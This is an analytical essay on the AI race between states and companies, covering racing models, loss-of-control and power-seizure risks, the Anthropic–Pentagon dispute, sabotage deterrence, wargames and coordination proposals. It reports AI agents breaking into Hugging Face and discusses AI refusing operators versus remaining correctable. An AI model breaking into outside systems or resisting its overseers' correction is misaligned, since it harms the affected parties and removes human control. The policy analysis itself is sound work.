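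The argument applies to Aschenbrenner, who makes both assumptions. It doesn't apply to an official who wants America to lead in AI for jobs and exports. Katzke and Futerman say that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The danger of war is also uncertain. Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. Katzke and Futerman also don't estimate how likely loss of control is. They show that this risk grows with the value of winning, but not whether it exceeds that value.

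They conclude that the superpowers are in a trust dilemma, also called an assurance game. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their table gives 2 to a state that holds back alone and 0 to one that races alone, which would make holding back better whatever the rival did. They presumably meant the reverse, since their text says that a state should race if its rival does. With those two figures swapped, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because they set the value of mutual restraint at 10, a figure chosen for illustration.

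Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start instead with a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because the decisive advantage may never come. Even then, racing is never the worse choice. Racing and restraint both earn 3 against a careful rival, while racing earns 1 instead of 0 against a racing one. But a lone racer can also lose control, and they do not lower the value of racing alone for that risk. Any such reduction would turn their table into an assurance game.

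### Power after a clean victory

Even if the United States avoided a war, finished first and kept its system under control, whoever controlled the system would have an advantage over Congress, the courts and the voters as well as every foreign army. Katzke and Futerman fear that control would fall to a few people in a company, a government project or the security services. A coup normally needs many helpers, some of whom may refuse, but a group with obedient AI would need far fewer. A hurried, secret project would also give legislators little chance to set rules beforehand.

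Aschenbrenner hoped to rely on the "wisdom of the Framers", who divided power among the branches of American government. Katzke and Futerman doubt that any constitution could restrain the holders of such a system, and think the best outcome might be an enlightened despot.

A more promising reply is that developers could train the AI itself to refuse unlawful orders, as a soldier should. Katzke and Futerman agree that the AI would need principles that override its operators' instructions. But a system that refuses its operators is also harder to correct when it is wrong, so protecting against a coup may mean giving up some protection against loss of control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that one danger may even rise as the other falls, because evidence that AI will not seize power for itself could make people more likely to use AI to seize power.

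Power in China is already highly concentrated, so someone sure that either China or the United States would win could still prefer an American victory. But the risk of an American dictatorship narrows the difference between the two outcomes, and that difference is the main reason to accept the other dangers of a race.

### Racing and restraint in numbers

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a government might weigh these risks. In their example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. It considers a Chinese superintelligence, controlled or not, exactly as bad as losing control of its own. Racing therefore carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and holding back carries a 20 per cent risk, so the government races.

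This leaves out other dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. Suppose racing also carries a 5 per cent chance of war, a 10 per cent chance that China finishes first anyway, and a 5 per cent chance that a small group seizes power with a system it controls. These figures are invented. In the table, each risk applies only if the United States has avoided the ones above it.

| If the United States races | Chance of this disaster | Chance of having avoided disaster so far |
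|---|---|---|
| A war stops the project | 5% | 95% |
| China finishes first | 10% | 85.5% |
| America loses control of its system | 10% | 77% |
| A small group seizes power | 5% | 73% |

Racing now gives a 73 per cent chance of avoiding disaster and restraint gives 80 per cent, so the government should hold back. Racing becomes the better choice if the chance that China builds superintelligence despite American restraint is above 27 per cent rather than 20 per cent. A lower estimated risk of losing control could also favour racing, but it would have to fall from 10 per cent to below 1.5 per cent.

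The example treats every disaster as equally bad, which favours racing. But when the physicist Arthur Compton discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere, he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk the end of humanity. Roussel and colleagues allow for such a view by valuing a catastrophe at −*C*, compared with 1 for a safe victory and 0 for a safe defeat if the winner takes everything. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based on surveys of researchers, and pausing carries none.

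For two equally capable states with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

- If *C* is below 1.6, both race.
- If *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- If *C* is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

If the loser gets 30 per cent of the prize, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8, so restraint is easier to sustain when the loser gets part of the prize. But "pausing" in this model means developing superintelligence with complete care, so if both states pause, one of them still wins, and does so safely. The model therefore makes a moratorium look more rewarding than it would be if nobody got superintelligence.

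Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear a catastrophe, and cite President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety as part of their evidence. Biden's successor revoked that order in January 2025, so the trend is less clear than they suggest.

The 20 per cent in the worked example is the chance that China would build superintelligence if America held back. A government could easily estimate it from the wrong evidence, because it can observe only how hard China works while American companies are going fast. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a state to be substantially less likely to race if its rival does not. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, with the values they use, a pause by the leader can also lead the state behind to pause, and at worst that state keeps racing as before.

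## How civilian and military competition feed each other

Governments that fear a rival's superintelligence are mostly watching private companies. OpenAI, DeepSeek and others build their systems largely for ordinary customers and would compete even if no government were interested. But armed forces can use the same models and chips, so a lead that a company gained by selling chatbots can look like a military threat to rival governments.

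### From a board game to a command post

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go. China's Joint Staff Department, which helps run the armed forces, took the victory as proof of what AI could do for military command and war-gaming. According to a Hoover Institution essay from around 2019, AlphaGo also made Chinese leaders worry that Western AI was superior, and this worry was one reason for their 2017 AI plan.

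Chinese officers were also studying the Third Offset, an American strategy for regaining a military advantage through learning systems and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had adopted it because China and Russia were catching up, and the strategy intensified China's modernisation. It is hard to tell from budgets why states arm, but in this case planners on each side were responding to the other.

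China's policy of *military-civil fusion* is meant to move civilian technology routinely into the armed forces. The search engine company Baidu set up a joint laboratory with part of a state-owned defence conglomerate to bring AI and cloud computing into military command systems. Tsinghua University was building a military AI laboratory with support from the Central Military Commission. According to the Hoover essay, the policy came partly from Chinese study of how well the American armed forces had drawn on private innovation. These examples are several years old and are better evidence of intentions than of results, and they don't show how much the Chinese armed forces get from DeepSeek or Moonshot today.

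American companies can refuse military work, but the work may just go to other companies. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to identify objects in drone footage, and Google helped. Thousands of Google's employees protested, so the company let its contract lapse in 2019 and promised not to build AI for weapons. The project continued with other suppliers, notably Palantir, and in 2025 Google dropped the promise.

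Foreign governments find it hard to tell civilian from military AI. Nuclear inspectors can measure uranium enrichment, which is about 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235 in fuel for most power stations and usually about 90 per cent in bomb material. There is no such test for a computer chip, and the same data centre could answer customers' questions in the morning and analyse drone footage in the afternoon. Suppose a country has 100 data centres and its armed forces use five. A rival that cannot identify those five may prepare for all 100, and the first country will then see a response far out of proportion to what its armed forces did.

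### The dispute over Claude

By early 2026 the American armed forces were using Anthropic's model Claude in classified systems, and had reportedly used it in the January operation that captured Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In February Defense Secretary Hegseth demanded that Anthropic remove its limits on using Claude for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Anthropic refused, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, a Romanian account of reports by Al Jazeera and Reuters. On 3 March Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally reserves for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. The designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

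In August a federal judge in California struck down the first designation as unlawful retaliation against Anthropic, as Kelley reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. The law behind the first designation covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, whereas the law behind the second covers "any person", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority also concluded that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of the company's statements about AI safety.

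According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on two pieces of evidence. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The court found it reasonable for the Pentagon to fear that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation.

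In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, though Samuel Morse thought a rehearing was likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026). The same day, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told CNBC that Anthropic was still a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, a broader restriction than the two limits Anthropic defended. "Who's in the supply chain for the Department of War besides weapons developers?" he asked, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

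The Pentagon's complaint is reasonable, since an army that relies on a model in battle has to know that it will work. But the ruling also means that a refusal can count as a safeguard in a civilian product and as a defect in a military one. A developer that wants military customers now has a reason to train its models to refuse less, even though training AI to refuse unlawful orders is one proposed protection against a coup.

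Competition adds to the pressure because a company with strict limits can lose customers to a more permissive one, just as a company that tests for longer can lose them to a faster one. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, and its rivals can take over the military part. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in September the Pentagon was already introducing other frontier models tuned for military use.

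However, OpenAI says that its own contracts with the Pentagon rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These limits sound so similar to Anthropic's that the quarrel was probably as much about who interprets them as about what they are. OpenAI adds that companies should help inform decisions about military use, "not make them alone".

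### What military demand does to civilian AI

Military customers bring AI companies money, secrecy, deadlines and exemptions from civilian rules. Governments developed stealth fighters and precision-guided weapons in closed programmes and could largely control who had access to them, according to Stimson Center's *The Red Cell Project*. AI companies have worked far more openly. As they take on classified work, people with security clearances may find faults that also exist in the public version of a model but be forbidden to discuss them.

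A government may even want to keep a fault secret so that it can exploit it. The US National Security Agency reportedly used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years before telling Microsoft. By then somebody had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. In May 2017 attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and disrupted at least a third of England's health service trusts.

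The dispute over Claude also led the Pentagon to set a deadline of 30 September, about seven months after Hegseth's decision, for ending all its work with Anthropic. That date had nothing to do with how long it takes to test a replacement. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon skipped any tests, but the V-22 Osprey shows what can happen when a programme has to meet a deadline that its testers did not choose.

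Laws often exempt military AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A developer that sells a model to both banks and armies must still follow the Act for the version it sells to banks. But if it builds a separate military version, European regulators cannot use the Act to ask how it tested that version.

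### Technology roulette

Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, argued in CNAS's *Technology Roulette* (2018) that having better weapons than everyone else does not make a country safe, because superiority can deter attacks but not accidents. He expected complex and poorly understood technologies to produce accidents, unexpected interactions and opportunities for sabotage, so the United States would sometimes "lose control of what it creates". His warning covered AI as well as viruses and radiation that escape by mistake.

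Danzig also warned that other countries soon copy new military technology, and that many of them spend less on safety. As an invented example, suppose the United States has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a serious accident with a new weapon, and nine other countries that copy it have a 2 per cent chance each. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one accident is about 17.5 per cent a year. If the United States eliminated its own risk entirely, the total would fall only to about 16.6 per cent. This illustrates why Danzig thought the United States had to help its opponents avoid accidents too, through shared warnings, common emergency plans and treaties.

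Danzig also had little faith in keeping "humans in the loop", meaning that a person must approve what a machine proposes. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries in Iraq shot down a British jet and an American one, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken the British jet for a missile, and the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. With so little time, an operator may simply approve the machine's mistake.

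Danzig did not measure how much rivalry adds to these risks, and he conceded that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. Armed forces are often slow to adopt new technology. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he criticised the Pentagon's rigid structure for giving AI and cyber operations too little weight. However, an institution that adopts a technology late may then hurry to catch up.

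### The two races compared

The table compares a civilian race between companies with a military race between states.

| | Companies | Armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears an accident | Customers, bystanders and the company itself | Soldiers and civilians, often foreign ones |
| Courts and regulators | Can order damages, fines or a halt to sales | Have little power, especially abroad |
| Shared research | Some, through papers, products and staff who change jobs | Little, except between allies |
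| Enmity | Usually moderate, because the loser can still make a profit | Often high, because the loser may fear conquest |
| Verification | Outsiders can test products, and the law can require inspections | Needs the rival's consent and may expose military secrets |

Victims of a military accident often cannot sue. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had survived a crash at sea but drowned, and his father blamed the design of the escape hatch. The US Supreme Court ruled that a military contractor is not liable for a design fault if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed the dangers it knew about. It is uncertain how well this rule would protect AI developers, because nobody can specify a language model's behaviour as precisely as the shape of a hatch.

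High enmity makes each side more willing to take risks, as in the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. Mistrust also discourages rivals from sharing what they know. At a conference in November 2026, Caroline Zier, a former Pentagon official who now works on national security at OpenAI, urged American negotiators to consider what China would give in return for any information they shared.

Even bitter rivals can share some safety measures. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with coded locks to prevent unauthorised use. American officials discussed the locks in public, partly to encourage the Soviet Union to adopt something similar. The locks did not help the Soviets win a war. AI safety methods may be harder to share, because a method that makes an AI system more reliable might also make it a better weapon.

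A military race is worse than a civilian one in some respects but easier to control in others. A defence ministry can order all its forces to follow the same safety rule, and none of them will lose customers by obeying. It can also refuse to accept a weapon until the maker fixes it. But nobody can give such orders to both sides.

### Escalation and preventive attack

A company that falls behind can copy its competitor, cut its prices or sell itself, but a state can also go to war. This gives the military race some dangers of its own, including escalation, in which each side answers the other's move with a stronger one. Automated systems could escalate a conflict before anyone understood what was happening. A similar process occurred in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when trading programs helped drive American share prices down by about 9 per cent, much of it within minutes. A five-second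 automatic pause on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped stop the fall, and prices soon recovered, but no comparable authority could pause two armies at once.

The other danger is preventive attack, which means attacking a rival now because it may be too strong to resist later. A state may do this even if its rival has no plans to attack. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor before it began operating. Iraq responded by expanding its nuclear weapons programme and moving it into secret facilities, so the attack may have increased the danger.

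Katzke and Futerman fear attacks on data centres, which could happen without anyone building a weapon. A company whose data centres mostly served shops and hospitals could expose its country to military danger just by competing for customers.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think the threat of such attacks could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they expect that no great power would let another build superintelligence alone, because the builder might use it to dominate everyone else or might lose control of it. To stop the project before it succeeded, rivals could first have hackers quietly spoil a model's training and, if that failed, bomb the data centers or their power supply. A state that expected this would have little reason to try. The three call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured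 destruction, and believe something like it already exists.

Unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens a country's cities after it attacks, this threat is to sabotage a single project before it is finished. To keep sabotage from turning into war, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend that countries build large data centres far from cities and make clear in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project.

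The main objection is that governments may be unable to tell when a project has become dangerous. A missile launch is visible, but progress towards superintelligence consists largely of code and test results. Suppose a rival runs 50 large AI projects, and only one is a serious attempt at dominance. Spies have a 90 per cent chance of recognising the serious one and a 10 per cent chance of mistaking each harmless one for it. On average, they would raise about six alarms, of which about five would be false. Attacking a nuclear power after each alarm, in order to prevent a disaster, would be very dangerous.

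Supporters can reply that spies would learn a great deal, because AI companies are poorly protected and the largest data centres are easy to see. Governments could also start with sabotage instead of bombs. Sabotaging a harmless training run by mistake would cost its owner money but would probably not start a war.

This reply works best for mild sabotage, which is the least likely to deter anyone. If hackers can delay a project by only a month, a state that expects to gain lasting dominance will start again and improve its security. Carrying out a threat severe enough to deter that state would do much more harm if the spies were wrong. Fear of sabotage could also lead states to hide their AI projects, as Iraq hid its nuclear programme after the 1981 attack, and then spies would make more mistakes.

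### Forty-three games

No one can observe how states would behave near superintelligence, but researchers have watched people act it out in a role-playing game called Intelligence Rising. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players, in four teams representing two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, the teams divided their research effort between projects and chose up to two other actions, such as passing a law or stealing a rival's work. They could keep their plans secret. A facilitator decided the outcomes, including whether a very advanced AI system turned out to be safe, sometimes by rolling dice.

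The three people who had run the games separately listed patterns they remembered, then grouped them together in a session led by a fourth researcher. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 games, so they mostly describe their findings with phrases such as "in most games", without exact counts.

In most games, governments competed through their companies by funding them, buying from them or forming partnerships with them. In a large minority, states competed directly, often by taking companies over. American companies frequently agreed to develop autonomous weapons in return for money or favourable policies. The history of Maven and military-civil fusion shows the same routes from civilian to military competition.

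In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the leader from finishing. It usually used cyberattacks, but sometimes troops and, in a few games, nuclear weapons. Military conflict never improved the outcome. Players sometimes agreed to slow down or to develop AI jointly, but at least one team usually broke the agreement in secret. The facilitators came away more worried about a direct war over AI.

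Companies in the game spent a lot of time telling governments how important AI safety was, then neglected it near the end. In almost every game, the facilitator asked the team about to release the most advanced AI whether it wanted to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever did. Teams sometimes paused earlier, and those games often turned out better.

These results are more useful for suggesting what could go wrong than for estimating how likely it is. The facilitators helped design the game, decided what happened in it and wrote the paper. They also built in a race by giving the teams goals to win and making companies outpace governments that did not act early. Most groups included people who already worked on AI or were training to do so, and all five conference sessions took place within the effective altruism community, where worry about AI is common. Of the 35 games not held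 entirely online, 21 took place in Britain and none in China. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that "China" usually took safety at least as seriously as "America" did, but this is evidence of how a mainly Western group of players imagines China.

The teams' refusal to wait is also less alarming than it sounds, because they often completed their most advanced AI on the last turn of the game. A team that held back then could lose, and it had no later turn in which to benefit from its caution. A real government or company would still exist the following year and could benefit from having waited.

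## Rules and agreements that ease the pressure on companies

The teams in Intelligence Rising had little to gain by waiting when they were about to finish first. Laws and agreements can change that for real companies. They can reduce the reward for being first, reduce the disadvantage of being cautious, make developers pay for the harm they cause, or let companies see how careful their rivals are being.

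### When rivals cooperate

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) explains what would lead competing developers to take care. All three authors were at OpenAI at the time. They use "cooperation" to mean that companies keep up an acceptable level of safety work while competing in every other way.

Call *p* the probability, in one company's eyes, that its rival will be careful. The company should be careful too if

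*p* × (both careful) + (1 − *p*) × (careful alone) > *p* × (careless alone) + (1 − *p*) × (both careless),

where each bracket stands for what that outcome is worth to the company. So there are five ways to encourage care: raise *p*, or change one of the four values. The table applies them to Alder, one of the two companies deciding whether to test an AI assistant.

| Condition | Outcome | Alder's profit ($ million) | Change that favours care |
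|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | Birch tests | – | More likely |
| Shared upside | Both test | 45 | Higher profit |
| Low exposure | Only Alder tests | 15 | Higher profit |
| Low advantage | Only Birch tests | 70 | Lower profit |
| Shared downside | Neither tests | 40 | Lower profit |

Alder gains $25 million by skipping its tests whatever Birch does, so trusting Birch would not change its decision. Trust could be enough in an assurance game, but here something has to change the profits before Alder would choose to test.

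One way to change the profits is to reduce the time and money that caution requires. Askell and colleagues suggest that companies work together on safety research, test datasets and benchmarks. For Alder, the time saved would matter more than the money. If a government paid the full $3 million for testing, Alder would still gain $22 million by skipping the tests, because they take two months. If companies developed shared tests that took less than ten days, Alder and Birch would both run them even at the old price, assuming that a head start's value is proportional to its length. However, in the extended version of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, better safety tools can also tempt bitter rivals to drop other precautions.

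### Promises

The Asilomar principle on race avoidance, which Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind endorsed in 2017, relies on trust alone. It does not define corner-cutting, and nobody checks whether the signatories avoid it. Askell and colleagues see some value in such statements, because each party learns that the others share its concern, but they admit that the commitments are still abstract.

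Other industries have tried more detailed voluntary programmes. American chemical companies adopted Responsible Care in 1988, but Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that its members were improving their environmental record more slowly than comparable companies outside it. Nuclear operators did better with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they founded after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island to inspect one another's plants and share good practice. Askell and colleagues suggest it works because a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor it and impose penalties.

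Nuclear operators also had less reason to compete. In 1979 most American electricity companies were regional monopolies, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a competitor. AI developers don't have this protection, so an inspection scheme would probably need stronger penalties to work as well for them.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made the more unusual promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-minded project that shares its values and comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. This could make a race considerably safer. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, suppose three teams with capabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 know one another's strength, and their enmity is 0.5. The leader chooses a safety level of only 0.2, so the risk of disaster is 80 per cent. If the second team withdraws, the leader is far enough ahead of the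 third to take full precautions.

But OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival shares its values and is close enough to AGI. To keep the promise, it would have to admit that it was losing and then help a competitor at the expense of its investors. It had no investors when it made the promise as a non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) still quotes the clause, but there is no public sign that OpenAI has ever acted on it, even though Anthropic led a prominent ranking of models in late 2026.

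### Sharing the prize

Alder and Birch could solve their problem with a contract requiring whichever company released first to pay the other just over $25 million. Neither would then gain by skipping its tests. Competition authorities would probably call this a cartel. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a way to share a much larger prize with the public rather than a competitor. They called it a *windfall clause*, a developer's promise to give away a large part of its profits if AI ever makes them extraordinarily large.

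Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, added this promise to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race. The winner gives a share τ of the prize to good causes. Companies value a dollar given to these causes at some fraction *v* of a dollar they keep, and the losers value the donation just as much as the winner does. Losing is therefore less bad than before, and the companies behave as if their enmity had fallen from *e* to

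*e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ + τ*v*).

The table shows the effect on two companies that know each other's capability, with μ = 1 and *e* = 1. A company's average result is scaled so that winning with a working AI and keeping the whole prize is worth 1.

| Share pledged | Risk of disaster, *v* = 0.6 | Average result, *v* = 0.6 | Risk of disaster, *v* = 0.2 | Average result, *v* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 0.17 | 67% | 0.17 |
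| Half | 49% | 0.28 | 60% | 0.14 |
| All | 0% | 0.60 | 0% | 0.20 |

Companies that care a fair amount about good causes do better by pledging half the prize to them than by keeping it all, because the AI is then more likely to work. Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign such a pledge when the race is more dangerous, and that they seldom want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. The pledge could take effect only if every competitor signs, to stop a company from holding back while its rivals commit.

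These results depend on *v*, how much the companies value the donations. If *v* is 0.2, pledging half the prize leaves the companies worse off than not pledging, so they would not sign. If *v* is zero, the pledge has no effect on safety, because it reduces the value of winning and losing by the same proportion. The choice of causes therefore matters, and companies may value the donations more if they have a say in it.

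A winner might also refuse to pay. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with such a windfall might be powerful enough to disrupt any lawsuit against it. A developer racing more for power than money may not mind losing profit. The clause also covers only extraordinary profits, so a company would still keep the ordinary sales it gains by releasing a chatbot a month early.

OpenAI once had something similar. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it replaced the limit with ordinary shares, and the non-profit kept about a quarter of them. A company can easily make a promise about a windfall that seems unlikely, but investors may press it to drop the promise as the windfall becomes more likely.

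### Making developers pay

Liability makes carelessness less profitable, but a company cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Governments could therefore require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that expected to pay for accidents would have a reason to inspect a developer's tests and charge careless companies more.

American law requires nuclear operators to buy about $500 million of insurance for each reactor site. If an accident costs more, all operators must contribute to a common fund of more than $16 billion. Such a fund gives each company a financial interest in its rivals' safety, which Askell and colleagues call a shared downside. But the law also limits the industry's total liability, so the public could still have to pay for the worst accidents.

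AI would be harder to insure because insurers have few past accidents to base prices on. Askell and colleagues also point out that some harms, such as declining trust in what people read online, are too diffuse to trace to one company. Courts act only after harm has occurred, so the threat of a lawsuit is little use against an accident that nobody could repair. In late 2026, a White House task force was considering how existing liability law could apply to AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

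### Rules for every developer

Drug companies, like AI companies, profit from speed. Askell and colleagues argue that regulation, liability and customers together keep drug companies' safety standards above a tolerable minimum.

The European Union has the strongest binding rules for general AI models. Under its AI Act, companies that offer the most capable models in Europe must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

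In the United States, binding rules have come from the states, including California, New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York's legislature first passed a version that also banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version without the ban.

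For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion in Europe and $3 million in New York. A $3 million fine would hardly deter a frontier developer, since Alder gained $25 million by skipping its tests in a market worth only $100 million. Even $1.5 billion might not deter a company that expected to dominate its rivals permanently. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is probably the stronger threat. Boeing, similarly, lost more from the grounding of the 737 MAX than from payments to victims.

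The New York law may do more to inform rivals than to punish anyone, because every developer has to publish its safety framework and each can see what the others claim to do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for developers to publish regular risk reports as well, and to have an independent evaluator review them. Without that review, a company that has cut its safety tests can still publish a reassuring document.

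None of these laws requires a company to get official approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must before selling a drug. The European rules also apply mainly to models placed on the market, so they may do little about a powerful model that a developer uses only for its own research. Models can also do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### The letter and the essay of 2026

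In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, a Washington think tank, they said that their companies were close to fully automating AI research and that this would pose serious risks. They asked the US government to develop the ability to control the pace of this research through international coordination. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". The letter did not bind the companies, and its signatories asked only for the option to slow down later.

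Dario Amodei went further on 12 September. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," wrote Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what badly aligned agents could do. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

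1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They check its training and safety practices and report incidents.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with other governments, including authoritarian ones.

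Openness builds trust between companies, but it can also make hostile rivals more reckless if it reveals how capable each of them is. Evaluators inside a company could solve this problem by confirming that the company had run its promised tests without revealing how good its next model was. This works only if the company cannot choose a friendly evaluator or dismiss an inconvenient one.

A limit on the rate of progress would be harder to define. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares it with Cold War treaties that limited missiles, which satellites could count. Unlike a satellite, an embedded evaluator could see what a data centre was doing, but someone would still have to choose what to limit. If researchers tripled the efficiency of training each year, a company could make rapid progress without adding computing power.

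In *Coordinated pausing*, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett had already proposed tying a slowdown to test results instead. Under their scheme, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work and notifies the others, who pause theirs too. Everyone resumes once adequate safeguards are in place. This would weaken a developer's incentive to explain away a bad result, because its rivals would have to stop as well. But each company would depend on its rivals to admit bad results, so the scheme would work better with a shared auditor.

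### What the other companies said

Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier AI development and promised that OpenAI would also accept evaluators with employee-level access. Musk posted, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. According to Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026), Hassabis supported a variation of the plan.

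Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers will never buy a dangerous product. But that incentive applies only to faults that customers notice in models they can buy.

The replies amounted to one fairly specific promise, to admit evaluators, and general support for slowing down. A company can admit evaluators on its own, but joint limits on progress need an agreement, and by early December the companies had announced none.

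In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation and listed voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken towards them. According to the blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei presented five elements as the least a good law should contain and opposed a broad federal law that would override state laws. Thezvi doubts that Anthropic's own standards are high enough to be a good model for the industry.

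### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. The accord is one page long and entirely voluntary, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The companies promised four layers of control:

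- Internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering other systems.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work.
- An outside auditor who checks them independently.
- An independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and has problems fixed.

The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could comply in full and still race.

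On 3 December the administration and the six companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December each company is to have an internal team and an external auditor, and to announce how it will set up its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The Chinese technology site IT之家 noted in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) that nobody had yet fully defined the "critical areas" the controls should cover.

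The companies are therefore due to hire auditors a month before they settle the minimum standards. Early audits may show only that a company has controls of some kind. The table shows the situation in early December 2026, before any of the accord's deadlines had passed.

| Proposal | What anyone had committed to | What had followed |
|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Nothing | Public support for pacing from company heads |
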